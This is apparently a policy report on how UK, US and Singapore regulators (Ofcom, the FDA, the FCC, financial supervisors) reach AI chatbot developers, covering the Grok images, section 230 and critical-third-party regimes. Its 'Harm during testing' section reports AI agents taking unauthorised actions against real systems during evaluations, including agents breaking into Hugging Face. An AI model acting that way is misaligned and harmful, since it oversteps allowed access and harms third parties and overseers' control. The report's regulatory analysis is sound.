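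The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not resolve whether a general chatbot is a device. It applies only to software that already meets the definition of a device, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it does not explain which functions meet it. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Some lawyers already doubt the FDA's authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

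Hundreds of patients, health-care providers and companies responded to the paper, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Covington expects formal policy to take months or even years. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

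## Chatbots and the legal categories of communications law

A company's duties under communications law depend mostly on the kind of service it runs, whereas medical device law applies according to what a product is for. A broadcaster chooses its programmes and is responsible for them. A telephone carrier passes on other people's messages without choosing among them, so it is rarely responsible for what they contain. Search engines and social media platforms fall in between, because they select and arrange material that others have made.

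A chatbot that writes its own answers fits none of these descriptions well. It does not carry anyone else's message, it replies to one person, and its answer may not come from a web page or another user. In the earlier example of the British woman who asks before an election how the parties differ, a television channel covering the same question would have to show due impartiality, but the chatbot's developer has no such duty.

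### Chatbot functions under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act became law on October 26, 2023. Woodhouse (2026) expects in *The Online Safety Act* that it will be fully in operation by mid-2027. The Act regulates user-to-user services, where people can encounter what other users post, as well as search services and services that publish pornography. User-to-user and search services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Pornography services must check their users' ages.

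Ofcom first explained how chatbots fit these categories in an open letter of November 8, 2024, according to Inside Global Tech's *Ofcom explains how the UK Online Safety Act will apply* (2025). *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Winston Taylor, traces the letter to several distressing cases, including the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot.

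| What the chatbot does | Category | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Lets users share its output or join a group chat with it | User-to-user service | Illegal content and child protection |
| Lets users build characters that other people can talk to | User-to-user service | Illegal content and child protection |
| Answers with live results from several websites | Search service | Illegal content and child protection |
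| Generates pornographic images, video or audio | Pornography service | Age checks |
| Answers one user from its training alone | None | None |

One product can appear in several rows. Ofcom (2026) explained in a statement of February 3 that the Act does not cover everything generated by a chatbot within its scope. The search duties apply if a chatbot finds instructions for self-harm on the web and repeats them, but not if it produces the same words from its training in a private conversation. A developer could in principle reduce its duties by switching off web search and sharing, though it would lose features that users want.

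An Ofcom official conceded that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupy a grey area, according to MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*. Winston Taylor points out that a chatbot may get its results from another company's search engine, and it is then uncertain whether the chatbot's developer runs a search service or is only a customer of one. Illegality is also hard to establish. Many offences require intent, and although the Online Safety Act accepts that a bot's output can amount to an offence, it does not settle whose intent counts.

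Ofcom has applied existing legal categories to AI services. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI "nudification" site, for lacking age checks, as Bird & Bird report. It later opened a similar case against Novi, whose companion chatbot had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. Age checks protect children from seeing sexual images, but they don't protect the people whose photographs the nudification site altered to make them appear naked.

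### The Grok images

In late 2025, users of the social platform X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a "deluge" of the resulting images on X. Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation on January 12.

People could use Grok through its account on X or as a separate service. X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could investigate whether X had done enough to stop the images from spreading there. But in its February statement, Ofcom said it could not investigate "the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". For that service, it could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

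The standalone service therefore exposed a regulatory gap, but there is no evidence that xAI offered Grok separately to avoid the Act, which would have been arbitrage. Other laws still applied. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on February 3. Sharing intimate images of adults without consent was already a crime, and from February 6 it was also a crime to create them or ask for their creation. But a criminal law that punishes users afterwards does not make a developer assess its product's risks in advance, whereas the Online Safety Act requires platforms to do so.

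The part of the case that the law covers has also moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on October 14, nine months after it began. By then, Ofcom had found that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to unverified accounts, and X had fixed the problem. Ofcom had also narrowed the case to illegal content, on which it had reached no finding.

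When someone asks Grok's account for an image and the account posts it, X and Ofcom could disagree about whether the image is user-generated content. On Winston Taylor's reading, content that a user makes with an automated tool is user-generated, but posts from an account that the platform controls are not, even if a chatbot writes them. X could argue that the image is a post from its own account, and Ofcom that the user made it with an automated tool.

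### What Parliament changed

On February 16, the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). The House of Lords went further on March 18, voting to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). The Commons rejected that proposal in April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). Two days after the Commons debate, the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

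Parliament gave ministers the power to create new duties rather than creating one itself. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, and from the use of AI services to commit the serious offences that the Online Safety Act lists as priorities. Ministers can give developers the same illegal content duties as platforms and search engines, and let Ofcom investigate and fine them. They can also remove some of the legal doubts described above, because the section's definition of illegal AI-generated content is not limited to material that users post, and because they may rewrite the Online Safety Act's provision on bots and criminal offences.

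The power does not cover lawful material that is harmful to children, which platforms must already keep from them. A misleading answer about an election, a pension or chest pain would also fall outside the power unless the answer was illegal. However, ministers may also extend the Act's duties on fraudulent advertising to AI services.

Ministers did not start consulting on how to use the power until December (UK government, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

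| Date | Step | Days since Ofcom's statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2026 | Ofcom states that it cannot investigate standalone Grok over illegal images | 0 |
| February 16, 2026 | The government promises to close the gap | 13 |
| April 29, 2026 | The power becomes law | 85 |
| December 8, 2026 | The consultation opens | 308 |
| January 26, 2027 | The consultation closes | 357 |
| Later in 2027 | The government plans to lay regulations | More than 357 |

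Parliament created the power within about 12 weeks, and ministers then took another 32 weeks to ask how they should use it. The delay looks longer if counted from Ofcom's letter of November 2024, but in that letter Ofcom mainly explained what the Act covered. Ofcom explained the exclusions in a document published on December 18, 2025, less than three weeks before it had to contact X.

As of December 8, 2026, the power is in force without the duties, so chatbots that were outside the Online Safety Act in February still have no obligations under it. In April, a peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) complained that ministers offered only an open-ended power and a progress report, which would "protect absolutely no one today". So far, the peer has been right about the illegal content duties.

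The same Act did create offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The offences address the most specialised products more directly than they address general assistants.

Separate rules for children would treat chatbots as a category of their own. The government plans a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots, according to SCL's *Social media to be banned for under-16s*, and compulsory breaks for users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). Eight in 10 children and two thirds of adults use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Those figures include chatbots that the Online Safety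 Act already covers, so they do not show how many people use chatbots outside the Act.

### The Federal Communications Commission and section 230

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has less power over chatbots than Ofcom does. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the FCC license broadcasters and regulate common carriers such as telephone companies, but gives it much weaker authority over "information services", which offer a way to generate, store, transform or retrieve information over a telecommunications network. A chatbot fits that definition closely. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not regulate how an internet provider handled traffic without tying the rule to a specific responsibility that Congress had given it. Another federal appeals court decided in January 2025 that broadband access is an information service.

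The FCC has dealt with AI mainly where people use it over the telephone network. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent to use them. The duty falls on the caller, not the developer of the voice model. An executive order of December 2025 told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws, but a president cannot add to the powers Congress gave the agency.

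Users harmed by a chatbot's words may have to sue, and the developer might then invoke section 230, a liability shield that Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", so people generally cannot sue a social network for a defamatory post by one of its users. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information is also a content provider, and the shield does not cover a company's own content.

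For a chatbot, the dispute is over who created the answer. A developer can argue that the words derive from other people's writing and the user's prompt, and that a chatbot resembles a search engine that displays extracts from web pages. This argument is plausible when the chatbot quotes a page, but weak when it invents an accusation, because no other person has provided that information. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI output of this kind would not be protected, but his remark was not a ruling. Legal protection could differ between two sentences of the same reply.

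Two prominent cases left the question open. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of the teenager whose death helped prompt Ofcom's letter sued the chatbot's maker. The company relied on the constitutional protection of free speech rather than section 230, and a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed the same month. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

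Losing the shield would not create a duty, since a claimant would still have to prove a legal wrong. Congress did impose one relevant duty in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, which applies mainly to services that provide a forum for users' content. It therefore covers such an image shared on X, but probably not one that a standalone generator shows only to its user. This is close to the British position before any new regulations.

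California has made companion chatbots a legal category of their own. Since January 2026, a state law has required their operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue.

### Singapore's online safety statutes

Singapore's online safety law covers specific services and harms. Amendments to its Broadcasting Act, in force since February 2023, let the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the communications and media regulator, impose codes of practice on designated social media services. The Act defines these services by interaction between users, so a chatbot that converses only with its user seems to fall outside the definition. A later code reaches chatbots indirectly by requiring large app stores to take steps to keep children from downloading apps unsuitable for their age.

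The Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 covers a wider range of online services and lets the government order them to remove or block material connected with listed crimes, such as scams. These orders work well against a fraudulent page but less well against a chatbot, which may have no published material to remove and can write something similar for the next user.

In November 2025, Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which creates an Online Safety Commission to help victims. The government planned to open the commission in the first half of 2026 and have it cover five harms at first, including harassment and the abuse of intimate images. The commission can direct whoever posted harmful material, the administrator of a page or group, or the platform to act, and victims can also sue.

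This law would help a woman whose photograph someone had altered with Grok and posted on X, because it covers AI-generated images as well as real ones. It fits private conversations poorly, because when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, no one has posted anything and there may be no material to remove. None of the three statutes has a separate category for chatbots, so whether they apply to one depends on what it does and whether its output spreads.

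### The free-expression objection

Extending these duties to chatbots could restrict lawful speech. A developer that faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, loses little by refusing a doubtful request. A novelist writing about suicide, or a student researching terrorist propaganda, might then get no answer. Detecting illegal requests may also require the company to monitor private conversations, which are more like drafts in a notebook than published posts.

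There are also practical objections. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, argues in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that chatbots would probably need their own rules, adding to a law that is already too prescriptive. Complicated rules make it harder for a developer to know what it may safely allow.

The government responds that families should have the same protection from illegal content wherever they encounter it. The limits of the British power support this response, since it concerns illegal content and serious offences, not lawful opinions, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Ministers can also carry over the Online Safety Act's requirement that services consider users' freedom of expression and privacy when they design safety measures. Ofcom's strongest remedy is a court order to block a service, but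 it does not expect to seek such orders routinely, because they affect free expression.

The objection has little force against rules on sexual images of children, because there are no lawful images of this kind for an over-cautious filter to block. It is much stronger for text about suicide or terrorism, where the same paragraph can be illegal encouragement or legitimate research depending on its purpose. A duty to assess risks and take proportionate steps leaves more room for such cases than the criminal offence the Lords proposed, though too strict a standard in the regulations could still push developers towards refusal.

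American developers can raise the same objection as a constitutional defence. In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. A developer that claims a chatbot's words as its own protected expression will also find it harder to argue under section 230 that somebody else provided them.

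## Why duties on licensed firms rarely reach the model developer

The gaps in financial, medical and communications law are easiest to see when people use a chatbot directly, because no licensed firm is between them and the developer. When a bank, hospital or broadcaster builds the same model into its own service, a regulator can hold that organisation responsible for the result. But the regulator's powers usually do not extend to the developer, even if the fault is in the model and the organisation could not have found it.

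### One defect in three sectors

Suppose a developer updates its model, and the new version occasionally drops the word "not" when it summarises a long document. Three British organisations use it. A bank's complaints tool changes "I was not told about the exit fee" to "I was told about the exit fee", and the bank rejects a valid claim. A hospital sends a family doctor a software-written letter recommending ibuprofen for a patient whose notes warned against it. A broadcaster runs a news caption saying that a court found a man guilty when it had acquitted him.

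The FCA can make the bank review its complaints and compensate customers. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, can question the hospital about how it checks its letters. Ofcom can penalise the broadcaster for failing to report news with due accuracy. If the hospital's software counts as a medical device, the MHRA can also question the company that built it.

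Each regulator can press its own licensee to add a human check or stop using the tool. None licenses the developer, so none can use those powers to order it to fix the tool. The mishandled complaint, the unsafe letter and the inaccurate broadcast would also look unrelated to the regulators, who might never learn that one update caused all three.

### What contracts can pass upstream

Financial regulators try to reach suppliers through the contracts of the firms they license. A British bank remains responsible for work it outsources. If the work is critical or important, FCA rules require the bank to secure access to the supplier's relevant data and premises for itself, its auditors and its regulators.

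With a good contract, the bank could catch the missing "not". The contract might oblige the developer to announce changes in advance, keep the old version available for some months and disclose known faults. The bank could then run a set of old complaints through both versions and compare the summaries before switching.

But the bank may have no contract with the developer. It might buy its complaints tool from a software company that rents the model through a cloud provider. Each contract binds only the two companies that signed it, so the bank is entitled to notice of model changes only if every contract in the chain requires it. A large bank can bargain for such terms, but a small broadcaster probably has to accept the standard ones.

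Audit rights also work less well for models than for data centres. An inspector can check who has access to a building or whether backup power works, but inspecting a model's billions of parameters won't show that it sometimes drops a word. Someone has to think of that error and test for it. A bank that finds the fault can claim compensation or change supplier, but it has no right to make the developer fix the version a hospital uses, and a confidentiality clause may discourage it from warning anyone.

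Most British financial firms do not claim deep knowledge of the AI they buy. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81 percent relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances. More than half said they had difficulty applying their usual model risk methods to suppliers' models.

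Third parties supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 percent in 2024. The total number of these systems also grew, so the number from third parties must have risen by more than half. Firms reported these figures themselves, and only about 100 completed the whole survey, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

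### What sectoral rules ask of developers in twenty jurisdictions

Regulators could in theory write sectoral rules that bind developers directly, but the August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues shows that they rarely do.

Five researchers searched official sources in twenty jurisdictions for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by July 30, 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models. They recorded each section that concerned one of four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each section, they noted who bore the duty and how binding it was. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing on a subject.

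This produced 101 documents, which the study calls instruments, and 382 provisions. An instrument counts as sectoral if it governs one field, such as finance or elections, and deals with AI in that field.

| What Schwab and colleagues counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments that are sectoral | 25 of 101 | 25% |
| Provisions in sectoral instruments | 97 of 382 | 25% |
| Sectoral provisions that fall on developers | 25 of 97 | 26% |
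| Sectoral provisions that evaluate the model itself | 4 of 97 | 4% |
| Enforceable provisions among those four | 0 of 4 | 0% |

All the enforceable sectoral provisions apply to systems already running inside a supervised organisation. Of the four provisions on evaluating the model, three come from Singapore's health authorities and one from a review by Britain's competition authority. Britain has twelve binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction in the study except the EU and Brazil. All twelve are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

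Finance shows why regulators nevertheless like the sectoral route. None of the five financial instruments in the study is a statute, yet the study classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at their next meeting, and in the United Arab Emirates it risks its licence. Supervisors can therefore act quickly, without waiting for a legislature, but they lack this leverage over a developer without a licence.

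The counts measure how much regulators have written, not how strict they are, because each section of a document makes one record. Language models did the first coding of about four fifths of the records, though a researcher checked every field. A more important limit is that the study leaves out general laws that apply to AI only incidentally, such as ordinary outsourcing rules. It therefore shows how little regulators have written specifically for developers, but not everything that existing law could require developers to do.

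The study is also inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but its findings include Article 30 of Korea's AI Framework Act as one. The Korean text supports the abstract. Under Article 30, companies need only try to obtain certification before they provide "high-impact" AI, which covers uses in fields such as health care and lending. Another article requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing. That duty can bind developers, but it comes from a horizontal law, not a sectoral regulator.

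### Reporting duties with old triggers

Regulators could still discover a shared defect if somebody had to report it. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reports of serious AI incidents. Eight of them use existing reporting systems for financial crime, cyber incidents, breaches of personal or health data, or online safety.

Using an existing reporting system has practical advantages, because firms already know whom to contact and the regulator already has powers over them. But the duty to report still applies only to the events it was written for, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however much harm it does.

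The missing "not" is such a failure. The bank has lost no data and its systems have stayed online. The hospital may record a medication error, and viewers may complain to Ofcom about the caption, but neither the hospital nor the viewers need to mention the model.

Governments can adapt reporting triggers from existing rules to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial institutions to file a report when a suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector go further and call for firms to report immediately if an AI incident might grow into a systemic risk, even before any harm occurs. The guidelines are voluntary, however, and set no deadline or penalty.

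Better reporting triggers would not bring the reports together. Every reporting duty in the study requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and no provision creates a body to compare reports across models and sectors. The bank could report to the FCA and the hospital to the Care Quality Commission without either regulator learning what the other had been told.

Britain's financial regulators will know more about firms' suppliers after March 18, 2027, when new rules on reporting operational incidents and third-party suppliers take effect. HSF Kramer expects the reports to help regulators identify suppliers that need direct oversight (*HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026). The reports could show that several banks use the same model, but only if firms name the developer as well as the company that sold them the tool.

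### Direct oversight of suppliers

Some financial regulators can already oversee a bank's suppliers directly. Britain introduced these powers because of concerns about cloud computing. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). A 2023 law then let the Treasury designate critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, can set and enforce rules for these suppliers.

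In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The Treasury's first designations took effect on July 13 and covered four cloud suppliers: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17, it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

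None of the nine designated companies is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop and sell models, but the Treasury designates individual legal entities, and regulators oversee only specific services. For example, the Treasury designated Google Cloud EMEA but not Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. A bank that rents a model through a designated cloud provider might therefore depend on a model that regulators do not oversee, even though they oversee the data centre it runs in. It is unclear from the announcements whether a hosted model can count as part of the critical service.

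Designated suppliers must manage their risks, including those from their own suppliers, and tell regulators and customers about major incidents. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* adds that they must submit a self-assessment and attend a review meeting every year. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not authorisation and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms.

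If the Treasury designated the developer in the example, the rules on managing changes to a service would be useful, because an update introduced the defect. The other rules fit less well, because a model that drops a word is still online. Regulators would have to argue that bad answers amount to a disruption. The powers also protect only the bank, since the hospital and the broadcaster are not financial firms.

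The case for designating cloud companies first was reasonable. In the 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers firms reported but 44 percent of the model providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. A bank may also find it easier to switch models than to move all its data to another cloud. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, welcomed the first designations and said the government might eventually need to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury still expects to designate only a small number of suppliers.

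The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In November 2025 its financial supervisors designated 19 suppliers, including the large cloud companies but no stand-alone AI developer. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud providers, even though some of their EU subsidiaries are on the list. The supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and fine it for withholding information, but they can only recommend changes to its service. If it refuses, national authorities can make banks suspend or stop using the service, so the last resort is still an order to the licensed firms.

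American bank regulators have older and broader powers under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets them examine and regulate certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. They do not have to designate the supplier first. The Act covers bookkeeping, statistical work and similar functions, so it could plausibly apply to a model that processes customer complaints for a bank. A developer might argue, however, that it sells a general tool and performs no service for the bank. The regulators do not publish a list of the suppliers they examine.

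Federal banking agencies have shown little sign of using their powers to set standards for the newest AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies spent the year leaving agentic AI, which can act on a user's behalf, outside their guidance. State attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction.

The regulator of credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, has less power to examine suppliers. Congress gave the National Credit Union Administration temporary power to examine technology suppliers amid fears that computers would fail in the year 2000, and let it expire at the end of 2001. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the regulator still lacked this power and repeated its 2015 recommendation that Congress consider granting it. If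 a bank and a credit union bought the same AI tool, a federal regulator could examine the supplier's work for the bank, but the credit union's regulator would need the supplier's cooperation.

| Regime | Suppliers it covers | Is a stand-alone AI developer covered? |
|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Nine designated by November 2026 | No |
| EU designations under DORA | Nineteen designated in November 2025 | No |
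| US federal bank regulators | Any that perform covered services for banks | Possibly, depending on its service |
| US credit union regulator | None | No |

### Failures that many firms share

Supervisors who examine firms one at a time can also miss a risk that each firm manages well. In a hypothetical example, ten banks each face a 1 percent chance of a serious model failure in a given year.

Suppose ten banks each use an AI model that has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the banks use different models that fail independently, the chance that at least one bank has a model failure that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The chance that all ten have one is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten use the same model and are affected whenever it fails, both chances are 1 percent.

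Whether banks share a model or use separate ones, an average of one bank fails every ten years, and a supervisor who examined any single bank would find the same 1 percent risk. But with a shared model, failures are rarer and hit every bank at once, so customers cannot simply turn to a competitor. In practice, failures would be less closely linked than this, because banks use different versions, instructions and checks.

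Mills considers this the most significant change for the FCA to monitor. He warns in his review that firms relying on similar models, data and infrastructure could behave alike and share points of failure. The effects of a change to one widely used model could spread quickly through firms and markets. AI agents at different firms might also cause trouble by reacting to each other, even if each one worked as intended.

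The evidence for this warning is mostly theoretical. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could manipulate prices by repeatedly responding to each other. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80 percent of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 percent gave them much autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. Dependence on suppliers is a more immediate concern. Wraight reports that 40 percent of respondents rated their critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected them to be one within one to three years.

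Mills recommends that the FCA supplement its supervision of individual firms with monitoring of the whole system, using AI to find patterns that no single firm can see. In the case of the missing "not", such monitoring might connect errors at several banks. It would not cover the hospital or the broadcaster unless their regulators shared what they knew. The FCA would still need a way to make the developer act on the findings.

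### Harm during testing

All these routes to the developer start with a licensed firm that uses the model. Before a model is released there may be no such firm, but the model can already cause harm when developers test it with tools and difficult tasks. In July 2026 two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

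A sectoral regulator has nobody to question about such a test, because the developer has not yet offered a financial, medical or communications service, and the victim may be in none of those sectors. The AI Security Institute understands the models better than most regulators do, but it tests only those that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes. Criminal laws against hacking apply in any sector, but they generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove when an AI agent chose the target.

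That month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Reuters reported on December 4 that the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's duties on developers, planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. Neither California nor the Commission was acting as a sectoral regulator. The Commission's authority is open to challenge because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

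## How the UK, the US and Singapore coordinate their regulators

California and the European Commission could take up the attack on Hugging Face because their powers are not tied to a sector. A country that relies on sectoral regulators also needs an authority with powers like these, and someone to combine what the separate regulators know. The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore have no single AI regulator, and each covers the gaps between its existing regulators differently.

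The UK, the US and Singapore differ in who has direct authority over a model's developer, which law applies when no sectoral rule does, and who coordinates the regulators and with what power. They also differ in who can change what a regulator covers, how quickly that can happen, and who receives reports of harm that crosses sectors.

### Why none of the three has an AI regulator

In a March 2023 white paper, Britain's Conservative government proposed that existing regulators apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. Ministers reasoned that these regulators understood the settings in which people used AI, and that legislating early could hold back the technology. The principles were not law, so regulators had no legal obligation to enforce them, as Kaleka (2024) points out in *The AI Gambit*.

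The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept this arrangement but changed its emphasis. According to Bird & Bird, regulators were expected to use their enforcement powers under the white paper, but were encouraged to promote AI in their sectors under Labour's action plan. In November 2025 a technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that "AI is already regulated in the UK" and that regulators could tailor their response to each context. Bird & Bird remark that models used across every sector are less of a problem if the regulators' role is mainly to promote AI, which is true only because regulators can promote a product without having power over the company that makes it.

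The American government rejects a central regulator more firmly. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March, opposes "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends relying on existing agencies with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. The stated aims are to speed up the use of AI across the economy and keep the United States ahead of other countries, and the White House sees fifty different state regimes as a threat to both.

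Singapore's government prefers to learn from companies before it legislates. In June 2023 Lee Wan Sie, an official at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), told CNBC that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI and would first study how businesses used it. Singapore depends on models built by foreign companies, and it wants those companies to test and sell their products there. IMDA has therefore written voluntary frameworks and matched its testing framework to American guidance, so that companies don't have to do the same work twice.

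All three governments assume that a sectoral regulator knows more about a particular use of AI than a central one would. This is a good reason to let the FCA supervise a bank's complaints tool, but it does not settle who should deal with the developer.

### Who can reach a developer directly

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, has no legal power over developers and depends on their voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that this cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

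The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is one of two British regulators with legal powers that cross sectors. It enforces data protection law wherever an organisation handles personal data, including when training models. In 2025 it planned to secure assurances from developers about how they protect personal information in their training data. But it has often dealt with the deployer, the company that offers the product to users. When it investigated My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, it pursued Snap. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap revised its risk assessment.

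The ICO's reach also depends on whether a company decides how to use personal data or only processes it for a customer, because processors have lighter duties. Bird & Bird report that when the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, it found that several had wrongly classed themselves as processors. The suppliers accepted all of the ICO's roughly 300 recommendations, but they had volunteered for the audits.

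A company that contests a fine can delay the ICO for years. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the internet, £7.5 million. Clearview argued that British law did not cover its activities. The ICO won an appeal in October 2025, and two months later Clearview got permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal.

The other cross-sector regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can examine the deals developers make and how they treat consumers. Since December 2023 it has investigated five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. It concluded that it lacked jurisdiction over four and cleared the fifth, Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection. Merger powers would not help with a faulty summary anyway, because they protect competition, not product accuracy.

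The US federal government also relies on cooperation to examine new models. In early June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Some US states have imposed duties on developers directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer of such a model has yearly revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whatever sector the model is used in. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

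These are horizontal rules, but they cover only extreme dangers. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that drops the word "not" could cause thousands of wrong decisions without causing harm close to either threshold.

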